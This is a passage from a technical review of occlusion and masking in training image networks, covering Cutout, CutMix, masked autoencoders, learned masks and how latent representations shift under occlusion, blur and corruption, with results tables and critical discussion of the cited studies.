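| Copies of each picture in the batch | Same crop, no holes (%) | Different crops, no holes (%) | Different crops, Cutout on about half of the copies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
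| 2 | 76.39 | 77.27 | 77.50 |
| 4 | 76.30 | 77.71 | 77.82 |

With two copies of each picture, different crops alone raised accuracy by 0.9 points, more than Hide-and-Seek did with identical crops. Adding Cutout to the different crops gained only another 0.2 points with two copies and 0.1 points with four, and the gain with four is within the variation between runs. Much of the benefit of paired occlusion may therefore come from having different versions of the same picture in one batch, whatever makes them different. The copies have to share a batch, because spreading four differently cropped copies over separate batches gave only 76.01%.

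With four copies of each picture, a network trained only on occluded pictures reached 77.75% accuracy, so it did not need whole pictures. Six 56×56-pixel squares hid about 29% of each picture on average. DeVries and Taylor had found that some nearly whole pictures were necessary, but their network trained on only one version of each picture at a time.

Choosing the location of the hole made little difference. Fong and Vedaldi also used a single square, covering 6% of the picture, to hide the part that mattered most to the network's output. For AlexNet and the VGG networks, this worked as well as hiding much larger random areas, but the best gain over the control was only 0.11 points. ResNet-50 did better with random holes.

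### Newer networks with labels

Recent experiments mostly test CutMix, which fills the removed region with part of another image. Yun and colleagues found that CutMix raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.32% to 78.60%, a gain three times as large as Cutout's. Because CutMix changes both the image and its label, these experiments cannot isolate the effect of occlusion.

CutMix still helps in current training recipes, including those for Vision Transformers. *Powerful Design of Small Vision Transformer on CIFAR10* (2025) reports that accuracy fell from 93.65% to 92.77% without it. In *VISTA* (2026), CutMix raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 65.37% to 68.45% on Tiny-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet reduced to 64×64-pixel images. CutMix added 1.7 points instead of 3.1 when the network also trained with the paper's own method, which uses earlier states of the network as teachers. Cutout's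 gain on CIFAR-100 also shrank when another technique was already in use.

*Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) added either CutMix or AutoAugment, a set of automatically chosen image alterations, to the same basic training recipe on CIFAR-100. Accuracy was almost the same, at 55.12% with CutMix and 55.22% with AutoAugment, but only CutMix made the network's attention more local, so that patches drew more on their neighbours.

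The colour of the hole also affects accuracy. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) group a picture's pixels by colour and fill the hole with the colour of the densest group. On Tiny-ImageNet, a ResNet trained this way classified both whole and occluded pictures more accurately than one trained with neutral-coloured holes. A hole in the picture's own colours probably looks less artificial, which reduces the mismatch between training and test pictures.

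### How much to hide when there are no labels

Masked pretraining improves accuracy when much larger parts of the image are hidden. Kaiming He and colleagues pretrained the same large Vision Transformer at different masking ratios and tested it on whole ImageNet pictures. Linear-probe accuracy rose steadily from 54.6% at the lowest ratio to 73.5% at a ratio of 0.75. After fine-tuning, any ratio between 0.4 and 0.8 worked well, and every ratio they tried gave higher accuracy than the 82.5% of a network trained from scratch.

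The accuracy of the probe, which cannot change the encoder, also depends more than fine-tuned accuracy on parts of the model unrelated to masking. At ρ = 0.75, replacing the decoder's eight blocks with one lowered probe accuracy from 73.5 to 65.5%, but fine-tuned accuracy only from 84.9 to 84.8%. He and colleagues explain that the last layers of an autoencoder specialise in reconstruction, and that with a shallow decoder the encoder has to do more of the reconstruction itself.

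Fine-tuning and training from scratch both used CutMix, a form of occlusion augmentation. The fine-tuned results therefore measure how much masked pretraining adds to such augmentation, not how it compares with training without occlusion.

The shape of the mask matters as well as its area:

| Hidden patches | ρ | Linear probe (%) | Fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 73.5 | 84.9 |
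| Large blocks | 0.5 | 72.3 | 83.9 |
| Large blocks | 0.75 | 63.9 | 82.8 |
| Regular grid, keeping one patch in four | 0.75 | 66.0 | 84.0 |

Masking large blocks made the task harder, with a higher training loss and blurrier reconstructions. Masking in a grid pattern made it easier, because every hidden patch had a visible neighbour, and the reconstructions were sharper. Both produced worse features than masking random patches at the same ratio, so neither a harder task nor a better reconstruction guarantees a better encoder.

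Random masks also replace much of the usual augmentation. Without random crops or mirroring, MAE still reached 84.0% after fine-tuning, although probe accuracy fell to 65.7%. Each pass hides different patches, so the same photograph gives a new training example each time. Consistent with this, Medina Moreira and colleagues found that new masks worked better than fixed ones.

### Drawing the masking ratio at random

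He and colleagues found their masking ratio by trial and error. Dong, Wang and Kluger (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Mask-Based Pretraining towards Universal Representations*, ask why a best ratio exists and whether it is the same for every feature. They reduce masked pretraining to linear regression, in which a model trained on n examples predicts one hidden number from d others. Raising the masking ratio ρ hides the target more often, which gives the model more examples to learn from (ρn), but it also hides the other numbers more often, which makes each example less informative.

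When the d numbers are uncorrelated and γ = d/n is greater than ρ, the expected squared error on a whole input approaches

1 − ρ/γ + ρ(ρ + κ) / ((1 − ρ)(γ − ρ)),

where κ is the strength of the noise relative to the signal, and an error of 1 is what the model would get by always predicting zero. The term −ρ/γ is the benefit of additional examples, and the last term is the cost of damaged ones. With γ = 5 and no noise, the error is lowest at ρ ≈ 0.28, but even there it is 0.97, hardly better than predicting zero.

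Masking becomes useful when the numbers are correlated, because a visible number can then substitute for a hidden one. The error can fall much further, and the best masking ratio is higher for targets that depend strongly on what the numbers share, so no single ratio suits every feature. The theory also predicts that masking helps only models with many parameters relative to the data, and that the best ratio depends on model size.

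In experiments with small networks, Dong and colleagues found that masking lowered linear-probe error on handwritten digits when the networks had enough parameters. In smaller networks, the error fluctuated and then rose. For convolutional networks trained on photographs of faces, the masking ratio that gave the best reconstruction of whole pictures rose from 0.6 to 0.7 to 0.8 as they doubled the network's width twice.

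R²MAE draws the masking ratio ρ at random from a range during pretraining instead of fixing it. This made almost no difference to accuracy on ImageNet. With ViT-Base and 150 epochs of pretraining, ratios between 0.6 and 0.9 gave 82.00% after fine-tuning, compared with 81.97% for a fixed ratio of 0.75, a difference of 15 images in 50,000. Fixed ratios of 0.5 and 0.9 gave 81.80% and 81.20%. Drawing from the whole range between 0 and 1 gave only 81.02%, so the choice of range still matters.

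The gains were larger outside vision. In two sizes of the language model RoBERTa, masking ratios between 0.15 and 0.4 raised average accuracy on four language tasks by about 0.4 points over the standard 0.15. On single-cell data from human brains, a combined score for predicting cell type, Alzheimer's disease and age rose from 0.667 with the best fixed ratio to 0.697. The improvement came from disease and age, while cell-type accuracy stayed the same. For DNA, the score for finding harmful variants in regulatory regions rose from 0.134 to 0.148, but R²MAE did no better than a fixed ratio for variants that alter proteins.

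### Learning where to put the mask

Shi, Siddharth and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Masking for Self-Supervised Learning*, argue that which parts of an image are masked matters more than how much is masked. Masking random patches usually leaves part of every object visible, so a network can often infer the rest from nearby pixels. Their method, ADIOS, trains a second network to generate the masks. The encoder learns to produce similar representations of the masked and whole images, while the mask network learns to make those representations as different as possible. A penalty keeps the mask network from hiding everything or nothing.

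"Adversarial Masking for Self-Supervised Learning" added ADIOS to three joint-embedding methods, SimCLR, SimSiam and BYOL, and trained a linear probe on each resulting ResNet-18 encoder. The table below gives the average accuracy over the three methods on a low-resolution version of ImageNet-100 and on STL-10.

| Masks | ImageNet-100, low resolution (%) | STL-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0 | 84.7 |
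| Learned (ADIOS) | 59.2 | 86.0 |
| Random patches, ρ = 0.75 | 43.7 | 78.4 |
| Random blocks, ρ = 0.3 | 46.4 | 80.7 |

The benefit of ADIOS depends on the method it is added to. On ImageNet-100, the average gain was 2.2 points, but BYOL gained 5.1 and each of the other methods gained less than 1. At full resolution, a version that uses less compute by applying one mask per step raised BYOL from 74.3 to 80.8% but lowered SimCLR from 77.5 to 76.1%.

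Shi and colleagues tested whether the position of a mask matters, apart from its size, on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple objects. They masked each scene using either its own object masks or those of a different scene, which cover the same area on average. The task was to list the colours and shapes present. The correct masks gave a score of 0.373 out of 1, the swapped masks 0.332 and no masks 0.352. ADIOS scored 0.377 without being given the objects' locations.

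Random masks lowered accuracy in this setting, although MAE relies on them. MAE drops the masked patches and is trained to predict them, while these encoders process the masked image and are trained to match its code to that of the full image. When a random mask covers most of an object, the codes can match only if the encoder ignores the object or infers it from the background. These experiments are thus evidence against adding random masks to this kind of joint-embedding training, but not against masked reconstruction.

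### Adding noise to masking

In *Improving Generative Pre-Training*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2024) compared masking alone with two existing methods that combine masking and noise. The combination might teach the encoder more, since noise mostly obscures fine detail while a mask removes whole regions. DiffMAE replaces the hidden patches with noisy versions of themselves, and MaskDiT hides some patches and adds noise to the others. With ViT-Base pretrained under the same conditions, neither method clearly beat masking alone on ImageNet, and neither did better on datasets of similar-looking birds, cars and aircraft.

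Hiding some patches completely worked slightly better than only adding noise. Choi and colleagues suggest that weak noise leaves the image almost intact, so the task is too easy for the model to learn much from it. Moving the restoration from the decoder to the encoder, which is kept after pretraining, also made little difference by itself.

Two further changes did help. One added the noise to the encoder's internal features rather than to the pixels. Of the four positions tested, the best was the second block, where the features still contain fine detail. The other change added a loss that keeps hidden patches from disturbing the processing of noisy ones. With both changes, accuracy rose on ImageNet and on the datasets of similar-looking objects, and the largest gain over masking alone on any benchmark was 8.1%. Noise can thus improve accuracy over masking alone, but the evidence comes from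 a design with several new parts, and all the tests used clean pictures.

### Better on whole pictures, worse on damaged ones

A controlled comparison can show that masking parts of the training images changes a network's accuracy on complete images, but this doesn't establish that the network handles occlusion better. Masking also makes the training images harder to memorise, which can improve accuracy on any new image. A network can also learn to handle masked images without getting better at anything else.

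Chun and colleagues found that Cutout changed robustness on CIFAR-100 in ways that the error on clean pictures didn't reveal. That error was 16.53% with Cutout and 16.45% without it. When a black square covered the middle quarter of each test picture, Cutout reduced the error from 72.19% to 27.00%. On pictures with noise, blur and other corruptions, it raised the error from 45.11% to 51.65%.

ShakeDrop lowered the clean error from 16.45 to 15.08% but raised the error under the black square from 72.19 to 78.69%. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) found a similarly weak link between clean accuracy and robustness for five other kinds of augmentation. Their results included every combination of higher or lower clean accuracy with higher or lower robustness.

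Masked pretraining made the largest encoder tested by He et al. more robust to corruption, but made the smallest less robust. They evaluated their fine-tuned encoders on ImageNet-C, where a lower mean corruption error is better. With the largest encoder, MAE had higher accuracy on clean images than training from scratch (86.9% against 83.1%) and a lower corruption error (33.8 against 41.3). With the smallest, ViT-Base, MAE also had higher clean accuracy (83.6% against 82.3%), but its corruption error was higher (51.7 against 45.8).

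## Measurements of the latent representation under occlusion and blur

A network can misclassify a damaged image because the damage moved the image's latent representation a long way, or because the representation was already close to the decision boundary. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these cases, so two groups also measured the representations. Deperrois and colleagues trained a small network with and without an occlusion task, and Shrivastava and colleagues damaged the input to a standard masked autoencoder in steps.

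### An encoder trained to return the clean code

The network of Deperrois and colleagues has an encoder f, which turns a picture of 32 by 32 pixels into 256 numbers, and a generator g, which turns such a code back into a picture. Each has four convolutional layers. Training cycles through three phases, which the paper models on waking and two kinds of sleep. For each batch of 64 pictures:

1. In the waking phase, the encoder computes the codes and the program stores them. Training adjusts both networks so that the generator can rebuild the pictures from their codes.
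2. In the occlusion phase (non-REM sleep), the generator makes a picture from each stored code, and the program covers parts of it with grey squares. The encoder learns to return the stored code.
3. In the adversarial phase (REM sleep), the generator makes pictures from mixtures of stored codes and random noise. An extra output of the encoder learns to tell them from real pictures, while the generator learns to make pictures that it mistakes for real.

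The loss in the occlusion phase is

L = ‖z − f(m ⊙ g(z))‖²,

averaged over the batch, where z is the stored code and m is the mask. Only the encoder's weights change in this phase. I-JEPA also predicts clean codes, but it has a separate predictor to do part of the work. Here the encoder's own output has to match the clean code, so the loss trains representation stability directly.

A constant code would reduce this loss to zero. The waking phase prevents that, because the generator cannot rebuild different pictures from identical codes. It also includes a penalty on each of the 256 numbers, proportional to

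μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²,

where μ and σ² are the number's mean and variance across the batch. The penalty is zero when the mean is 0 and the variance is 1, and it grows without limit as the variance approaches zero. The encoder therefore can't make its codes look stable by shrinking them all.

For each batch, the program randomly picks a square size between 1 and 8 pixels and a probability between 0 and 1. It divides the pictures into squares of that size and masks each square with that probability. Training therefore includes masking ratios from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

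### Leaving out the occlusion phase

To find out what each phase contributes, Deperrois and colleagues trained versions of the network without it. They froze the encoder and trained a linear probe on its codes for clean pictures. The table gives the mean and standard error of the probe's accuracy on clean test pictures after 50 epochs, over four random initialisations.

| Phases used in training | CIFAR-10 (%) | House numbers (%) |
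|---|---|---|
| All three | 58.25 ± 0.70 | 78.92 ± 0.40 |
| No occlusion phase | 58.00 ± 0.34 | 73.25 ± 0.22 |
| No adversarial phase | 46.00 ± 0.43 | 42.30 ± 1.51 |
| Waking phase only | 42.25 ± 0.54 | 41.93 ± 0.65 |

On clean pictures, the occlusion phase made no measurable difference to probe accuracy for CIFAR-10 but raised it by 5.7 points for house numbers. Without the occlusion phase, probe accuracy tended to decline when training continued for many more epochs, which suggests that the phase limits overfitting.

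The next test used the same probe on occluded pictures. The program divided each picture into 64 squares of 4 by 4 pixels and raised the share it covered from 0 to 100%. Accuracy fell to chance for both networks, but much faster for the one trained without the occlusion phase. The CIFAR-10 result is easier to interpret because both networks started with the same accuracy on clean pictures, so the gap under occlusion shows a difference in how much accuracy they retained. For house numbers, some of the gap was present before any square was covered.

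The codes changed in the same way. With 30% of the squares covered, the distance between clean and occluded codes, divided by the distance between classes, was significantly larger without the occlusion phase. In a plot of the house-number codes along their two main directions of variation, the codes of occluded digits lie close to those of clean digits in the full model, but far from them without the occlusion phase.

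Leaving out the adversarial phase instead produced stable codes that were poorly grouped by class, and the probe classified only 42.3% of clean house numbers correctly. Stability and class grouping also interfered with each other. In the networks without an adversarial phase, Deperrois and colleagues had to halve the weight of the occlusion loss because at full weight it affected the probe's results on whole pictures.

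The compared networks share their architecture, data and remaining losses, so the ablation is good evidence that the occlusion phase caused the added stability. It is weaker evidence that the grey squares did, because leaving out the phase also removes one of the encoder's updates in every cycle and the practice of recovering codes from generated pictures. A network trained with the same phase but without the squares would have isolated their effect, but the ablations do not include one. They do include a version in which the phase used mixtures of codes and noise instead of single stored codes, and its representations were significantly worse.

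Blake Richards, who reviewed the paper for *eLife*, called the gain on occluded pictures "a wee bit trivial/obvious", since the phase trains on occluded pictures. Deperrois and colleagues agreed that the phase is best understood as data augmentation that mainly protects against occlusion. The test squares were of the same kind as the training squares. But the result is slightly less trivial than Richards suggests, because the occluded pictures used in training all came from the generator, and the stability carried over to occluded real pictures.

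It is uncertain whether the result would hold for larger networks. The full model reaches 58% accuracy on CIFAR-10, far below the 95% of a ResNet-18 trained on labels. The dataset's 32-by-32-pixel images also contain few separate parts that could substitute for one another when some are hidden.

### Hiding the patches that matter most

Shrivastava and colleagues studied a network of practical size, the ViT-Base version of MAE, fine-tuned to classify ImageNet photographs. They used 50 photographs from each of ten classes, including several dog breeds, balloons, mosques and speedboats. They computed the code for each photograph by averaging its patch codes, the same average that the classifier uses.

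They first checked that the choice of random mask hardly affects the code. For each of several photographs, they drew 100 random masks with the same masking ratio. The resulting codes pointed in nearly the same direction. Their lengths, which cosine similarity ignores, were also similar, ranging from 92.4 to 95.4 for one photograph.

For the main test they hid the most important patches first. They estimated importance with attention rollout, a method that multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers. The average cosine similarity between clean and occluded codes fell as follows:

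| Patches hidden (%) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.954 |
| 20 | 0.856 |
| 50 | 0.852 |
| 70 | 0.805 |
| 90 | 0.665 |

Most of the early change in similarity came when the share of hidden patches rose from 10 to 20%. Hiding another 59 patches, which brought the share to 50%, lowered the similarity by only 0.004, and accuracy was still high. Accuracy dropped sharply once more than 60% of the patches were hidden, but it was still 60.8% with 90% hidden and only about 20 left.

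Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that the network does not depend on the patches it attends to most and can recognise a picture from whichever patches remain. The results are consistent with this, but the choice of classes may have made the task easier. The least-attended patches probably show a lot of background, and open water strongly suggests a speedboat when the other classes are mosques and dogs. The targeted masks may also be less severe than they seem, because attention rollout only estimates importance, and the paper doesn't compare accuracy under these masks with accuracy under random masks of the same size.

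The ten classes also seem to be easier than average. With the weakest blur, accuracy on them was 89.8%, while He and colleagues reported 83.6% for an encoder of the same size on clean images from all 1,000 classes. With only 500 photographs, an accuracy of about 80% has a standard error of 1.8 points, so small differences between conditions mean little.

### Blur moves the code and the accuracy at different times

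The blur test had ten levels. Each combines a window size, which limits how far a pixel's colour can spread, with a standard deviation, which sets how evenly the blur averages within the window. Five of the levels show the pattern:

| Level | Window (pixels) | Standard deviation | Cosine similarity | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 5 × 5 | 1 | 0.966 | 89.8 |
| IV | 5 × 5 | 9 | 0.907 | 87.4 |
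| V | 7 × 7 | 2 | 0.884 | 82.6 |
| VIII | 7 × 7 | 15 | 0.852 | 81.2 |
| X | 11 × 11 | 5 | 0.790 | 80.8 |

Similarity and accuracy both fall from the first blur level to the last, and Shrivastava and colleagues describe the decline in similarity as consistent with the modest decline in accuracy. But the two measures fall at different levels. Between levels IV and V, accuracy dropped by 4.8 points while similarity dropped by only 0.023. Between levels VIII and X, similarity dropped by 0.062, nearly three times as much, while accuracy dropped by 0.4 points. The average shift of the codes therefore poorly predicts how many answers a given blur will change.

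Even the strongest blur is fairly mild for this network. The blur window is 11 by 11 pixels, smaller than one 16 by 16 patch, so the blur removes texture and lettering but leaves the outline of a balloon or a boat intact.

Similarity also varied widely between pictures, which the averages don't show. At the strongest blur, it was about 0.915 for correctly classified pictures and 0.289 for misclassified ones, and the paper reports a similar contrast under occlusion. Weighting these figures by the shares of correctly classified (80.8%) and misclassified (19.2%) pictures gives an average of 0.795, close to the measured 0.790. Most codes therefore changed little, and the misclassified fifth of the pictures accounts for two thirds of the total shortfall from a similarity of 1.

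This is the study's most direct evidence that errors accompany shifts in the code, but the setup partly guarantees the contrast. Fine-tuning pushes the codes of different classes apart, and the classifier uses only the code. If the network classifies a picture correctly at first and then incorrectly, the picture's code must have moved into another class's region. A fairer test would be whether the size of the shift under weak blur predicts which pictures the network gets wrong under strong blur.

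Not every error involves a large shift in the representation. At the weakest blur, the network misclassified about 10% of the pictures. The average similarity over all pictures was 0.966, but it could not have exceeded 0.93 if the misclassified pictures had averaged only 0.289. They must have averaged at least 0.67. Some of them were probably misclassified before any blur, so a stable representation would have kept them misclassified.

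### Features inside the attention heads

Two codes can point in similar directions even though many of the features that produced them have changed, so Shrivastava and colleagues also examined the features inside the network. Each of the 12 layers of ViT-Base has 12 attention heads, and each head computes 64 numbers for every patch as a weighted average over the patches. The researchers treated a number as an active feature if its magnitude was high. For each head, they found the features that were consistently active in clean pictures of a class, then counted how many stayed active in the damaged versions.

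Under occlusion, a large share of the features stayed active until 50 to 60% of the patches were hidden. The number of active features then fell quickly, especially in the deeper layers, where several heads lost most of their common features. Accuracy dropped sharply at about the same point.

Under blur, most heads kept their features until the strongest level, where losses rose sharply. Most of the decline in accuracy had already happened by level V, and accuracy was the same, 80.8%, at the two strongest levels. These figures contradict the paper's link between the rise in feature losses and the start of the decline in accuracy. Feature retention thus tracks accuracy under occlusion but not under blur. Counting features also treats them all alike, so it cannot distinguish the loss of a feature that identifies a balloon from the loss of one that responds to the grain of the photograph.

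### Does masking deserve the credit?

Shrivastava and colleagues did not run the same tests on a network trained without masking, so their results show how stable one fine-tuned MAE is, but not whether masked pretraining made it stable. The stability could also come from the Vision Transformer's architecture, the labels, or the CutMix augmentation in MAE's usual fine-tuning recipe.

Shrivastava and colleagues compare MAE with an ordinary Vision Transformer only on whole pictures. In every layer of MAE, patches draw on others that are on average 80 to 120 pixels away, while the early layers of the ordinary network concentrate on nearby patches. The values for the ordinary network come from an earlier paper. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that heavy masking forces the encoder to use distant patches, because the neighbours of a visible patch are usually hidden. They also found that the codes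 of different classes begin to form separate clusters around the ninth or tenth layer of the pretrained encoder, before it has been trained on any labels. Both observations make it plausible that masking helps, but neither was made on damaged pictures.

Kong and Zhang's CKA comparison included networks trained without masking. It supports the view that masking is a cause of stability when patches are missing, but it does not cover blur.

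For other corruptions, the lack of a comparison could be misleading, because a network can score well on corrupted pictures even if masking has made it worse at classifying them. On ImageNet-C, Shrivastava and colleagues report accuracy above 75% for many types of damage, including all the weather effects, defocus and motion blur, reduced contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression, with a steeper decline under noise. They regard this as strong robustness, but in the comparison by He and colleagues, masked pretraining raised the corruption error of an encoder of this size.

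The same network performed poorly on two other test sets. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, such as paintings, which change texture and local detail throughout the picture. ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs that are difficult for image classifiers. Neither set includes clean originals of its pictures, so the distance between f(x) and f(x̃) cannot be measured. The network's stability under blur and missing patches evidently does not extend to changes in style or to unusual views.

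### When a shifted code becomes a wrong answer

For a linear classifier, one can calculate exactly how much a shift matters. Let w be the difference between the weights of the correct class and those of its closest rival. The margin by which the correct class wins then changes by

w · (z̃ − z) = ‖w‖ ‖z̃ − z‖ cos φ,

where φ is the angle between w and the shift. The change can never exceed ‖w‖ ‖z̃ − z‖, so a small enough shift cannot alter the answer. A longer shift may alter it or not, depending on φ.

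*Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection* (2026) tested models that process images together with text, comparing the shift in an image's latent representation with the change in the model's decision margin under several kinds of corruption. Large changes in the margin occurred only when the representation shifted noticeably, but shifts of similar size came with very different margin changes depending on the type of corruption. A threshold on the size of the shift that works for blur may therefore fail for noise.

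*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) found that placing text over a picture could leave the models' answers unchanged while greatly shifting the picture's latent representation. The average shift was 0.177, more than three quarters of the average distance between the representations of two randomly chosen pictures (0.228). Moving or rescaling the picture produced much smaller shifts relative to that baseline.

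A network can also lose accuracy when its representations shift only slightly. *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (2026) tested networks that locate the joints of a human body. With 30% of the picture occluded, the representations of a network trained to be stable under Gaussian noise moved by 0.060, compared with 0.279 for an ordinarily trained network. Yet the stable network's accuracy fell steadily as occlusion increased, while the ordinary network's rose slightly at 10 to 20% occlusion. The paper explains that Gaussian noise does not resemble occlusion, so training against it did not prepare the network for hidden joints. Because locating joints depends on fine spatial detail, the result might be less extreme for classification.

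Heavier damage moves codes further and also removes more of the evidence for the label, so severity is a common cause of any correlation between shift and error. In *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie*, Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao (2026) averaged the patch codes after every layer and followed the averages through the network. The paths of clean and corrupted pictures became easier to tell apart as severity increased. Shrivastava and colleagues held severity constant by comparing correctly and incorrectly classified pictures at a single level of blur, although the same blur can destroy more of the evidence in one picture than in another.

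How codes scatter may matter more than how far they move on average. *HOLE* (2025) grouped neighbouring codes of a ViT-Base network into clusters, using CIFAR-10 pictures with noise, blur, fog and compression. Near the end of the network, clean pictures formed 33 clusters, while pictures with the strongest Gaussian noise formed 128. Each cluster still contained mostly one class, so corruption had split the classes rather than merged them. Accuracy fell further as the classes became more fragmented. A classifier with one set of weights per class can easily misclassify some of these fragments, in which case retraining it on codes from corrupted pictures could recover part of the lost accuracy.

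Tsybina, Tyukin and colleagues (2026), in *The Neuromorphic Supremacy*, measured the gaps between classes. They trained two networks on clean black-and-white digits and then flipped 30% of the test pixels. A small Vision Transformer scored about 43%, and a convolutional network that received its input through a filter of simulated brain cells scored above 80%. The spread of codes within each class differed only moderately, at 0.84 of the overall spread for the Vision Transformer and 0.73 for the filtered network, but the distance between the two closest classes was about twice as large in the filtered network (0.72 versus 0.35). When another digit covered half of the picture, the best filtered network scored 87% and the plain Vision Transformer 68%, and the filtered network again had the wider gap between its closest classes. This second comparison is unfair because the filtered network was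 tested on only five of the ten digits, which makes them easier to classify and to separate.

These correlations don't show whether moving the codes back would restore the correct answers. Sabour and colleagues tested this by adding small modules to a trained Vision Transformer, which they otherwise left unchanged. The modules learned to bring the codes of corrupted pictures closer to those of cleaner versions at every layer. On CIFAR-100 pictures with the most severe corruption, the variant that needs no clean pictures raised accuracy from 61.6% to 74.9%. Reducing the shift probably contributed to this gain, but the modules also learned to match the classifier's outputs on the cleaner pictures, and the method adjusted the modules' strength during testing to make the predictions more confident.

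## Experiments in which test perturbations differ from training ones

A network trained on images with grey squares may later have to classify images obscured by hedges, fog or raindrops on the lens. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim et al., 2025) analyzes when training linear models removes variation unrelated to the label. This depends on whether the model learns from labels and, if it doesn't, on whether it reconstructs inputs or matches their codes.

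### How closely augmentation must match the nuisance

In their model, each input x is the sum of a useful signal and nuisance variation γ. The signal varies along k directions and the nuisance along all the others. In photographs of cars, the nuisance might be haze, which varies from one photograph to the next whatever the make. Training changes each input to

τ(x) = x + θ + αγ′.

Here θ is ordinary augmentation noise, chosen without regard to the nuisance, and γ′ is a new random draw from the same distribution as γ. The factor α is the alignment between augmentation and nuisance. Training never deliberately alters the haze when α = 0, and when α = 1 it adds haze that varies as much as the haze already in the data.

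When training uses labels, a large dataset makes up for poor alignment. Each make of car then appears about equally often in light and heavy haze, so haze no longer correlates with the label, and the best linear classifier gives it no weight. Van Assel and colleagues prove that this happens at any α, including zero.

Without labels, more data cannot make up for poor alignment. If the augmentation in a joint-embedding method leaves the haze unchanged, both copies of a photograph have the same haze, and the model can match them by the haze as well as by the shape of the grille, however many photographs it trains on. Reconstruction has a similar problem because the model has to restore the haze along with the rest of the picture. For both methods, the alignment α must exceed a threshold even if the dataset is infinite.

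The thresholds differ because the methods rank directions differently, and a code of k numbers has room for only k of them. If the data have variance v along a direction and augmentation adds variance t, the paper's formulas amount to these scores:

reconstruction: v²/(v + t)

joint embedding: v/(v + t)

Each method keeps the k directions with the highest scores. The first method scores a direction by how much keeping it lowers the reconstruction error, so directions with large variation score highly whether or not that variation is useful. The second uses the correlation between two altered copies, which depends only on the ratio of v to t.

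Suppose the signal has variance 1 and ordinary augmentation adds 0.25 to its variance but nothing to the haze. The signal then scores 0.8 under both methods. Haze with variance 4 scores 4/(1 + α²) under reconstruction, so α must exceed 2 for the haze to score below the signal. Under joint embedding it scores 1/(1 + α²), so α only needs to exceed 0.5. If the haze has variance 0.5 instead, it scores below the signal under reconstruction without any alignment, while joint embedding still needs α above 0.5.

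In general, let η² be the lowest reconstruction score of any signal direction and δ the lowest joint-embedding score. Joint embedding needs less alignment than reconstruction if the variance of every nuisance direction is above η²/δ, and more if every variance is below it. In the example, η²/δ is 1, the variance of the signal. If some nuisance variances are above η²/δ and others below, this condition does not determine which method needs less alignment.

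Van Assel and colleagues tested the theory with linear models on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and single-cell data. They summarized each example in 50 numbers and appended 50 more of pure noise. When the noise was strong, reconstruction failed to find the signal even with many examples and high alignment, while joint embedding succeeded once α was large enough.

The model assumes that signal and nuisance lie in separate directions. A hedge in front of a car violates this assumption because it adds texture to the same pixels where it hides the car. Van Assel and colleagues raise the same concern about spatter, a corruption that imitates splashes on the lens.

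### Pretraining on corrupted pictures

They then tested deep networks on ImageNet-100 with three corruptions from ImageNet-C. They compared MAE with two joint-embedding methods, BYOL and DINO (an early version of DINOv3), and trained a linear probe on each frozen encoder. The table gives the probe's accuracy at severities 1 and 5, with the relative drop in brackets.

| Corruption | MAE (%) | DINO (%) | BYOL (%) |
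|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 64.9 → 46.8 (27.9) | 68.7 → 60.2 (12.4) | 66.7 → 58.7 (12.0) |
| Gaussian noise | 61.6 → 44.8 (27.3) | 67.6 → 59.0 (12.7) | 67.2 → 56.4 (16.1) |
| Zoom blur | 64.1 → 51.3 (20.0) | 69.4 → 64.9 (6.5) | 70.1 → 63.8 (9.0) |
| Average relative loss | 25.1 | 10.5 | 12.4 |

These figures measure how well each method learns from corrupted pictures, not how well encoders trained on clean pictures cope with corrupted ones. According to the appendix, the pretraining pictures were corrupted too, each with a single corruption that stayed the same in every epoch. The mismatch is therefore between the corruption and the augmentations, as in the theory.

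MAE and DINO are the fairest comparison because both used ViT-Base with the same optimizer settings and number of epochs, whereas BYOL used a ResNet-50. MAE still lost more than twice as much accuracy as DINO.

The result agrees with the theory but does not confirm its mechanism. Only Gaussian noise resembles the additive nuisance in the linear model, since pixelation and zoom blur mainly remove detail. Even for Gaussian noise, the analysis by Medina Moreira and colleagues gives a reason to expect the opposite result, because a masked autoencoder gains nothing by encoding noise that is independent from pixel to pixel. The default augmentations for DINO and BYOL also include Gaussian blur, while MAE's do not, which may help explain why MAE's relative disadvantage was greatest under zoom blur.

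Experiments on CIFAR-10 test the role of alignment more directly because they change the augmentation while keeping the method fixed. Van Assel and colleagues corrupted the whole dataset, then randomly added more of the same corruption during training. This raised VICReg's probe accuracy from 43.5% to 70.9% with the heaviest fog, and SimCLR's from 49.0% to 67.1% with slightly lighter fog. The added fog did not have to be as strong as the fog in the data.

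Augmenting SimCLR's training data with the matching corruption improved its performance in 67.5% of cases, across 16 corruptions at five severities. This is weak evidence, because each case compared two strengths of added corruption with none. If an improvement at either strength counted, chance alone would produce improvements in about two thirds of cases. The large gains under fog are more convincing. Under spatter, the most similar of the 16 corruptions to occlusion, SimCLR did best without added corruption.

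Supervised training on the same corrupted data was less sensitive to the corruption than SimCLR, as the theory predicts. Under fog and frost, supervised accuracy stayed fairly stable as severity rose, while SimCLR's could fall from about 80% to 40%.

### From grey patches to foliage

In OASIC, a recent study of occlusion, Gijzen and colleagues classified partly covered cars by fine-tuning DINOv2 together with a small classifier. When training included no occlusion, foliage and rubble lowered accuracy far more than grey regions did, and smoke was less harmful than either. Attention maps suggest that foliage and rubble did more harm because they often drew the network's attention to themselves, whereas under grey regions it stayed on the visible parts of the car.

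The severity of the training occlusion also matters. Gijzen and colleagues trained a separate model for each maximum severity p from 0 to 100%, in steps of 10%. Grey regions covered a random share of each training picture, between 0 and p. Each model did best on test pictures with a severity close to its p, and no single model was best at every severity. Models trained with a high maximum were still competitive on lightly covered cars, presumably because their training had included such pictures.

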